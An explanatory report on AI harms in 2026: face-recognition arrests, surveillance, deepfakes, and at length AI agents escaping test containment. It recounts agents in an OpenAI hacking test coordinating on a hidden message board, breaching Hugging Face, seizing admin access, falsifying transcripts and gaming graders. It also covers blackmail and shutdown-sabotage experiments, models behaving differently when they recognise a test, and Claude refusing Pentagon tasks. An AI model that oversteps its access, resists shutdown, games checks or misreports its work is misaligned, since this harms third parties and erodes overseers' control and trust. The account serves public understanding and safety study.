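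In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers in Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a statement from the civil liberties group that represents him, explains that an employee had run grainy surveillance photos through a face recognition program. A restaurant worker then picked Dillon out of a set of photographs. The worker's choice didn't independently confirm the match, because the software had already selected Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect, while the other faces were random. According to the lawsuit, police didn't tell the court that a search of licence plate records had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

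The ACLU knew of 15 such arrests in the United States by June 2026. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota (Underhill, 2026, *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months*). Britain has had at least one case, in which police arrested Alvi Choudhury for burglary after a false match. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, his lawyer, Gould (2026), quotes a statement by police and crime commissioners that the lack of known harm until then had been "more by luck than design".

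Fifteen is a minimum, because people whom police release quickly may never learn that software led to their arrest. Nobody knows how many searches American police have run, so the number of arrests doesn't give an error rate. Better software could have prevented Dillon's arrest, but police could also have prevented it by checking whether he had ever been to the town.

### The case for the cameras, and against them

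Police argue that live face recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise spend weeks looking for. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in a year, of which more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. In one case, the cameras picked out a convicted stalker who was under a court order not to hide his browsing history. Officers found that he was hiding it, and he went to prison. The force says it immediately deletes the face data of people who don't match and has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert.

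It is harder to show that the cameras reduce crime. During a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, police made 173 arrests and recorded 10.5% less crime than in the same months a year earlier, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. But the force compared Croydon only with its own earlier figures, so the fall may have had other causes.

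Better accuracy would not satisfy most opponents. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, objects to losing the "freedom to live without constantly identifying ourselves to the state", and a system that made no mistakes would threaten that freedom more. The police reply that the cameras identify only people on the watchlist. That is a good answer as long as the list includes only people the police have strong reasons to find, so it matters who can add names.

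The British government is considering extending live face recognition to "general immigration enforcement", which could include civil breaches as well as crimes, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). In earlier trials at the Welsh port of Holyhead, immigration officers recorded 10,264 faces and got two alerts.

On the day those plans became public, the government also proposed a law and an independent watchdog for police use. Before deploying cameras, police would need grounds to believe that wanted people might be in the area. This would limit the cameras' reach and make wanted people a larger share of those scanned, so a larger share of alerts would be correct. The European Union went further in February 2025, when it banned live identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist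 attack. It also banned collecting online photographs indiscriminately for face databases, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025).

### Language models that read messages

There is less public evidence about the use of language models to read people's communications, because intelligence agencies don't publish logs of what they read. In March 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had been training a model similar to ChatGPT on intercepted Palestinian conversations, so that analysts could question it about people under surveillance. It was unclear whether the unit had used the model yet. The same month, Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, so that it could cancel the visas of those who appeared to support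 Hamas.

The base-rate problem applies here too. A model that scans a million messages and wrongly flags one in 1,000 will cast suspicion on the writers of about 1,000 innocent messages. The error rate may also be harder to measure than for faces, because an officer can check whether two photographs show the same man, but officers may disagree about whether a joke about a bomb or a protest slogan expresses support for terrorism.

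AI companies have found some people trying to build monitoring tools. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would collect posts about protests against China in Western countries. The operators claimed that their reports went to Chinese authorities. The tool seemed to run on an open model from Meta, so banning the accounts couldn't switch it off. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted a plan for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI's reports are good evidence that people connected to the Chinese state want such tools, but weak evidence of how many of the tools work.

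### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over whether an AI company may refuse surveillance work reached the American courts. The Defense Department had been using Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025 and later insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

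Anthropic's argument about surveillance depends on how much the law already allows. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. If so, "all lawful uses" would include surveillance that was lawful mainly because nobody could do it on a large scale.

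The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful tasks the military could carry out, and it worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

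The courts have split, partly because the department relied on two different laws. In August a judge in California struck down one designation and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that its motives didn't matter under this law. The dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the law's wording.

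Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Neither ruling decided whether the surveillance that Anthropic feared would be legal.

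### Sexual images without consent

Anyone with a photograph of a classmate can now use AI to make a sexual image of her. Such deepfakes became popular in 2017, when making one took some skill. With "nudification" apps, users only have to upload a clothed picture. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that apps that exploit pornographic deepfakes have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times, although a download doesn't show that someone made an image of a real person.

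Bengio and colleagues consider the harm well documented but say systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), one of the few large surveys, covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of these, 2.2% said someone had made or shared such an image of them, or threatened to, and 1.8% admitted to doing one of these things themselves. The true share of victims could be higher, since many never find out. The survey also predates the newest tools.

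Most known targets are women, who account for roughly 99% of the material online according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). That figure probably reflects published images, often of celebrities, and may not describe those that circulate privately in a school or workplace. Politicians are frequent targets too. Entrevue cites a German think tank that found 50 members of the European Parliament linked to pornographic deepfakes.

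### Grok and the European ban

In January 2026 the problem became much more visible because of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. Users replied to women's photographs with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Users didn't need a special app, and the picture could appear directly under the victim's own post, where people who knew her would see it. Entrevue says Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit images, some of them of minors. "Explicit" may not describe all of them, since one of the best-known showed the Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini.

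Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, British and European regulators opened investigations, and X announced limits on the image tool. The episode led the European Union to add a ban to its AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or operate AI systems in the Union that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general tools without adequate safeguards as well as apps made to generate such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

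The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the Union were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce the Act. The ban will probably restrain large companies more than anonymous sites abroad. App stores and payment services are therefore important, because those sites need customers to find and pay them.

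Some critics also think the ban places too heavy a burden on victims. It protects people only if they are identifiable, so a woman may have to show that a picture depicts her. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, would instead require whoever makes or shares an image to prove that the person shown consented.

### Why a false image violates privacy

Calling these images a privacy violation may seem odd, because the body shown isn't the victim's and the images reveal nothing true about her. If privacy is defined narrowly as the protection of true information, the wrong is closer to defamation or harassment. The *AI Risk Repository* groups such images with fraud.

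But defamation depends on people believing something false. Suppose a man sends his colleagues a sexual image of a woman they work with and tells them that AI made it. Nobody is deceived, yet she has lost control over who sees her in a sexual way, and she has to sit in meetings with people who have looked at the picture. A hidden camera in a changing room would take away the same control. The image also depends on her real face, because a stranger's face would not have the same effect on her or her colleagues. Under European data protection law, too, information about an identifiable person can be personal data even when it is false.

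## Have AI systems acted outside human control?

Propagandists, stalkers and police forces were behind the harms described so far, but in 2026 AI agents did damage that nobody had asked for. In July, about 700 agents in a test at OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that the agents were probably its own. Nobody has yet documented loss of control in the strict sense, and here OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing.

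### Failures, unauthorised actions and loss of control

If a shop owner asks an AI agent to clear out her old emails and it also cancels a standing order, it has taken an unauthorised action. If it deletes a supplier's invoice because it mistakes it for an advertisement, it has only made an error, as a spam filter might. In both cases, she can revoke the agent's access and repair the damage. She would lose control in the strict sense if the agent kept acting after she revoked its access, using accounts she could not find or close.

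Other definitions are less strict. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*. By that definition, people could lose control of a system and still stop it in the end. Lawyers for the state of California use the phrase even more loosely in a lawsuit filed in November 2026. They claim that OpenAI admitted it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports. Most of those events were probably unauthorised actions that ended when someone stopped the agent or its test finished, but OpenAI has published too little about them for outsiders to check.

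### How reward can teach an agent to cheat

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually refine it by reinforcement learning. They give it a task, such as repairing a program, and let it make many attempts, which an automatic grader scores. An algorithm then adjusts the model's connection strengths to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader often checks only the result. If the model changes the grader's tests so that a broken program passes, it scores as well as it would for a real repair, and training makes it more likely to change the tests again. Researchers call this reward hacking.

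Hard tasks make training more likely to reward cheating. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 100 times, 90 times honestly and 10 times using a forbidden shortcut. If 5 of the honest attempts and 8 of the shortcuts succeed, cheating earns 8 of the 13 rewards despite making up only a tenth of the attempts, so training pushes the model towards cheating. If the task is impossible to do honestly, cheating earns all the rewards.

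OpenAI found real cases of this when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the July attack. In one, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, on a site that offered no way to set the time. It gave itself full control of the computer and used that to change the time. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents became increasingly likely to probe their surroundings like this.

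This behavior requires a grader that can't distinguish good shortcuts from bad ones, but not a machine that resents its makers or wants to be free. OpenAI admits that the boundary is hard to draw, because it often wants agents to find shortcuts. For example, a manager would praise a programmer for reusing a colleague's solution, but a program that only checks whether the software works has little way to distinguish that from copying a hidden answer.

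Training against one kind of misbehaviour may cause another. Hindustan Times describes an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI, which disclosed the event on 18 November, suspected that the cause was training meant to make models resist instructions planted by attackers, but wasn't certain.

### Blackmail and shutdown experiments

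Before these incidents, the best-known evidence came from laboratory tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic invented a company and gave models from several developers control of its email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

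Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. It asked them to solve a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the instructions didn't tell it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did.

Critics objected to these scenarios and to how people described the results. The blackmail scenario supplied a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left the model few ways other than blackmail to avoid being replaced. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared such research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when scientists read far too much into striking anecdotes. They thought that studies of scheming AI often lacked proper control conditions and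 described models in words better suited to people. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the shutdown test and blamed ambiguous instructions, since the model had been told both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. Once they stated that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

Palisade responded with a larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), in which some models still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to. The rate of interference reached 97% in some conditions. Anthropic's researchers agreed that their scenario was contrived and said they had seen no such blackmail in real use. They defended it as a stress test meant to identify possible problems before they occurred.

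The blackmail rates are nearly useless for predicting what a model will do in an ordinary office, because the researchers built the scenario to make blackmail likely. They are good evidence, however, that safety training had not ruled out blackmail in models people were already using. The objection about ambiguous instructions is probably right about much of o3's behaviour, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because people outside laboratories give conflicting instructions all the time.

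### Models that recognise tests

In the Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so the comparison isn't clean. But it suggests that a model may do well on a test partly because it recognizes the test.

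Bengio and colleagues add that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In December 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its stronger models notice signs of an artificial setting and adjust their behavior to what they infer the developers expect. But РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) also reports that the models that scored highest for reasoning about how they would be assessed heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. Tests can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is, and evaluators can't correct for the error unless they know which.

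The July attack raises a different problem because the agents broke into a real company while taking a test. They had identified it as a test, and much of their written reasoning was about how to pass it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which weren't supposed to reach the internet or one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

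OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the trouble back to May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another messages on a shared server during training | No response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
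| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | No response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to link its agents to the attack on 20 July; it went public the next day |

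The agents ran code on 41 components of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the breach mainly harmed Hugging Face, which had to contain an intruder it couldn't identify and reported the breach to the police. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

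Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood what the message board meant. OpenAI made the connection ten weeks after the first message.

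### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' messages and reasoning: two from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. When researchers write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are mostly summarising the reasoning it wrote before acting, which may not fully explain what it did.

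The trouble began with problems that no model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. These made up 198 of the test's 898 problems (22%) but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer it let them work. It had trained the main model to be unusually persistent.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the answer. Most of their work after that went into trying to fool this second check. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The attack was unnecessary either way, because OpenAI had never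 implemented the second check and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because the board's research seemed useful and because they were inclined to help their peers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", which doesn't fit what the investigators later read. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits the evidence better, since the agent was willing to break in but wasn't aiming to cause damage.

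The cooperation is harder to explain by reward alone. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments that would help the rest, and a few pressed others to volunteer if they were nearly out of time. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work in teams using an approved tool, and that the habit spread to settings where nobody had approved teamwork.

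Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, and only a small minority were on the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This suggests that the other agents did not take part mostly because they never found the board.

The agents also falsified some of their own records, disguising actions as something else in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases investigators found were small trials aimed at the automatic grader rather than at people, but a false record can mislead anyone who reads it.

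This investigation is the best outside evidence on any of the 2026 incidents, but it has limits, which the investigators acknowledge. They agreed their seven questions with OpenAI, which chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential details. They had six days on site, couldn't run the main model, and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they say are often unreliable. They also say they worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions.

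### Other incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported similar incidents. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software published by one model ran on 15 systems. Meta has also said its AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, NPR reports. By then, METR had collected 44 cases in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

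*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the company's September disclosures, the first under a new reporting framework. A review of how OpenAI's agents had behaved on US government websites over the summer followed a week later. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found access keys for Department of Education data, and others that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's site, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Neither agency found that non-public information had leaked.

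Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). These delays matter more than the growing number of known cases, which is partly a result of OpenAI starting to look for them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds further allegations, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Inc. Russia names Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among the places involved. It also reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents, some of which reached employees' personal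 data. If that is right, the agents violated the privacy of people nobody had directed them to target.

Nobody has published the total number of agent runs behind these incidents, so the escape rate can't be calculated from public data. Eighty escapes would mean the models were nearly unusable if there were a thousand runs, but that they almost always stayed within bounds if there were a hundred million. Even at the lower rate, one escape can do a great deal of harm.

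### Two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI shut down nearly all use of the July model within three days of making the connection, and on 25 July it stopped all training and operation of the model and its derivatives. Four days later, the company found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

The second pause came in September. On the 20th, a research model in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that another AI model OpenAI had assigned to watch the training caught this. That was an improvement on July, when the decisive clue came from the victim's investigation as well as OpenAI's own alert. But the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*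 (2026).

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, and cut them off from the internet when it resumed. It has since built a central system, Control Room, that can halt any research model within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the models stop working until it is back, so an escaping agent would gain nothing by sabotaging it.

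Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had built this model to sell, so this is the clearest sign that the problem extends beyond research prototypes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the July attack "a complete mistake" in November and said the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), he also defended OpenAI's policy of releasing systems step by step, arguing that some risks appear only when a product is used in the outside world. That is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT, but it doesn't fit the July attack well, because the main model was a prototype that was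 never supposed to reach the outside world.

### Badly set-up tests or an early warning?

One interpretation of the events of 2026 is that companies ran dangerous tests carelessly. OpenAI set its agents impossible tasks, removed safeguards, let them share a server with exploitable flaws, and did not act on an alert two weeks before the attack. Better engineering could have prevented all of this. OpenAI's later experiments support this interpretation. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its ordinary products, though it calls some of these results preliminary. A separate program that reviews agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

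California's lawyers take the harshest version of this view. They dismiss talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Both sides blame the conditions of the test, but they disagree about how predictable the result was. The warning signs from May onwards support California's account, at least on whether OpenAI could have foreseen some kind of escape. The DAIR Institute, which insisted in 2023 that builders, not their artefacts, are accountable, could fairly cite the case as an example.

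The other reading is that July was an early warning of what more capable agents will do. Its supporters can accept everything in the first reading and still point out how briefly each repair lasted. OpenAI fixed the shared server on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on the 7th. By the 9th, the agents had built a new message board and found another way onto the internet, using flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about. A company can secure a test only against tricks it can anticipate, and anticipating them gets harder as the agents improve. The September escape also happened at OpenAI, when the company already had the lessons of July to draw on.

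A hundredfold reduction can also leave many incidents when a product has many users. For example, if one unrestricted run in 20 led to an attack on something out of bounds, the safeguards would reduce that to one in 2,000, or 500 in every million. The real rate should be far lower because ordinary users rarely set agents impossible hacking problems, though they do set impossible tasks, usually without realising it.

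On balance, the incidents count as an early warning, because the behaviour came from how companies train agents as well as how they test them. OpenAI's data show that agents probed out of bounds more often as training progressed, though nobody had asked them to. Bad configuration explains why the agents got as far as Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them kept going after recognising that they shouldn't.

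### Does the judgement of early 2026 still hold?

Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, now speaks of "significant loss of control events", and points out that OpenAI's agents took over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face. He is using the phrase in its looser sense, and the record is mixed on whether AI systems have escaped control in the strict sense.

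| What loss of control would take | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Escaping containment | Happened several times, at more than one company |
| Going unnoticed | Happened for days, and in some cases months, mostly without much effort to hide from people |
| Surviving attempts to stop it | Agents stopped when OpenAI ended their runs, but what they left behind helped later agents |
| Pursuing aims beyond the task | The July agents were after a passing score |

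The third row is the least reassuring because some of the group's gains outlasted every agent in it. Activity on the message board collapsed on 12 and 13 July because most of the agents' runs ended. Yet on 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier ones had stored on the shared server and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its systems to remove what the group had gained.

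The fourth row is the best evidence that the judgement still holds. An agent aiming for a passing score has little reason to continue after its test ends, and a group of such agents is much easier to stop than a group that tries to keep running indefinitely. (The argument about superintelligence includes reasons why a far more capable system might try to do that.) OpenAI's agents were careless about its rules, but no sign has emerged that they resisted its staff's control once staff intervened.

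Bengio and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, but one of the reassuring reasons behind it has weakened. They reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Five months later, hundreds of agents kept up a joint operation for days and broke into a professionally defended company. The two aren't directly comparable, because the agents in July failed at most of what they tried and, as attackers, needed only a few successes. Current and former OpenAI employees have gone further and warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", in a statement quoted in the lawsuit. Their warning is argument rather than evidence, but they may have seen incidents that the public hasn't.

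More evidence may come from a pilot programme that OpenAI announced in November. METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and a fourth organisation are to examine its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models sabotage their developers' work or hide what they do. It may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. The July inquiry left open the most important question, whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because it was outside the investigators' brief. OpenAI has since restricted access to the main model.

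## What other harms do critics list, and how strong is the evidence?

Critics list other harms, some well measured and others still mostly theoretical. For example, economists have found an employment gap among young workers in jobs that AI can partly do, but the case that AI will concentrate wealth and power rests mainly on argument. People also disagree about which harms matter most. Experts surveyed in late 2025 worried most about weapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power, while ordinary users complain far more about privacy and unfair treatment.

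### Discrimination in automated decisions

A model trained on past decisions also learns any unfairness in them. Suppose a bank has rarely lent to people from one part of a city. A model trained on its records may reject applicants from there even if the bank removes race and religion from the data, because an address can stand in for both. Models also tend to make more mistakes about groups that appear less often in their training data.

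The clearest measurements of bias come from face recognition, such as the British tests in which an older police program made far more false matches for Black people than for white people. Bias in hiring is harder to check from outside. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found 5,380 posts about automated hiring and evaluation among complaints about AI on Reddit. One applicant spent nearly an hour recording answers to a dark screen and was rejected within five minutes. The applicant thought an AI had judged their expressions and tone of voice, but could not confirm this or compare their treatment with anyone else's.

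Proof that a program is biased doesn't show that it made things worse, because recruiters and loan officers discriminate too. An expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the example of formulas that estimate kidney function. Some overestimate it in certain patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance doesn't cover, so dropping the formula could leave them no better off.

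### Lost jobs

Employers can use AI for some tasks they used to hire people to do. Beginners are probably the easiest to replace, because their tasks are often the simplest to specify and check. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap concerns one group of workers, not the whole labour market, and the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". The figure also doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI, because employers may have hired fewer beginners, and some of the people they didn't hire may have found other work.

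Remote work could explain the same gap without AI. Most jobs that a language model can help with are done on a computer, so people can also do them from home. Employers whose staff work from home may avoid hiring beginners, because beginners learn a lot by sitting next to experienced colleagues. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at jobs that are easy to do from home but hard for AI. If the gap appears in those jobs too, remote work is probably part of the cause.

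### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

A few videos posted online give fraudsters enough material to copy a person's voice. A fraudster can then phone the person's parents in that voice, claim to have had an accident and ask for money. Businesses are at risk too. In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

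Fraud and similar manipulation are common in the AI Incident Database, but nobody knows how much of this fraud would have happened without AI. Criminals impersonated relatives and bosses long before they could clone a voice, and a victim often can't tell whether the caller used AI or was a good mimic.

### Electricity use and exploited labour

Critics also object to the large amount of electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but that includes data centres used for other purposes, such as storing photographs and streaming films. Electricity use is easy to measure, but the damage depends on where the power comes from. A data centre that keeps a coal plant open does much more harm than one that pays for a new wind farm.

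Models also depend on people who label examples and rate answers. In 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text to help make ChatGPT safer earned less than $2 an hour. AI companies often hire such workers through contractors, so it is hard to know how typical those conditions are. Gig workers also complain about algorithms that set their pay. Rowe and colleagues found 34,023 posts about this from delivery drivers, data labellers and others. Many described the pay as unpredictable or deceptive, but the posts give only the workers' side, and the researchers could not check them.

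### Criminal hacking

Breaking into a computer system usually requires finding a flaw in its software and writing code that exploits it. AI can do part of both jobs. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the expert survey, tells Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that AI lets people who couldn't hack before attempt it and helps experienced hackers work faster. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them.

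AI agents can also break into a company by themselves, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. They are a new target for criminals too. One Reddit user described a coding assistant that got an error during an installation and ran a command hidden in the error message, which let a hacker into the user's computer.

It is less clear whether AI will increase the total damage from hacking, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. That helps a large software company more than a small hospital that hasn't updated its computers for years.

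### Biological weapons

Critics fear that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Much of the information is already public, but laboratory work also takes practical skill, such as noticing that a cell culture has gone wrong. A chatbot might supply some of that skill by answering questions as they come up.

In the only randomised trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks related to making a virus, 153 people attempted the tasks, about half with mid-2025 AI models and the rest with only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

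The result is evidence against a very large effect, but a trial this small would probably have missed even a doubling of the true success rate. Newer models may help more, and the trial didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who might be more dangerous than novices.

### Concentration of wealth and power

The companies that build the most capable AI are among the best placed to profit from it. They can spend the profits on more computing power and better models, which makes it harder for others to catch up. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues called this "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because such a cycle is hard to reverse by technical means alone. Even a company with a safe model could gain enormous influence over its customers and government.

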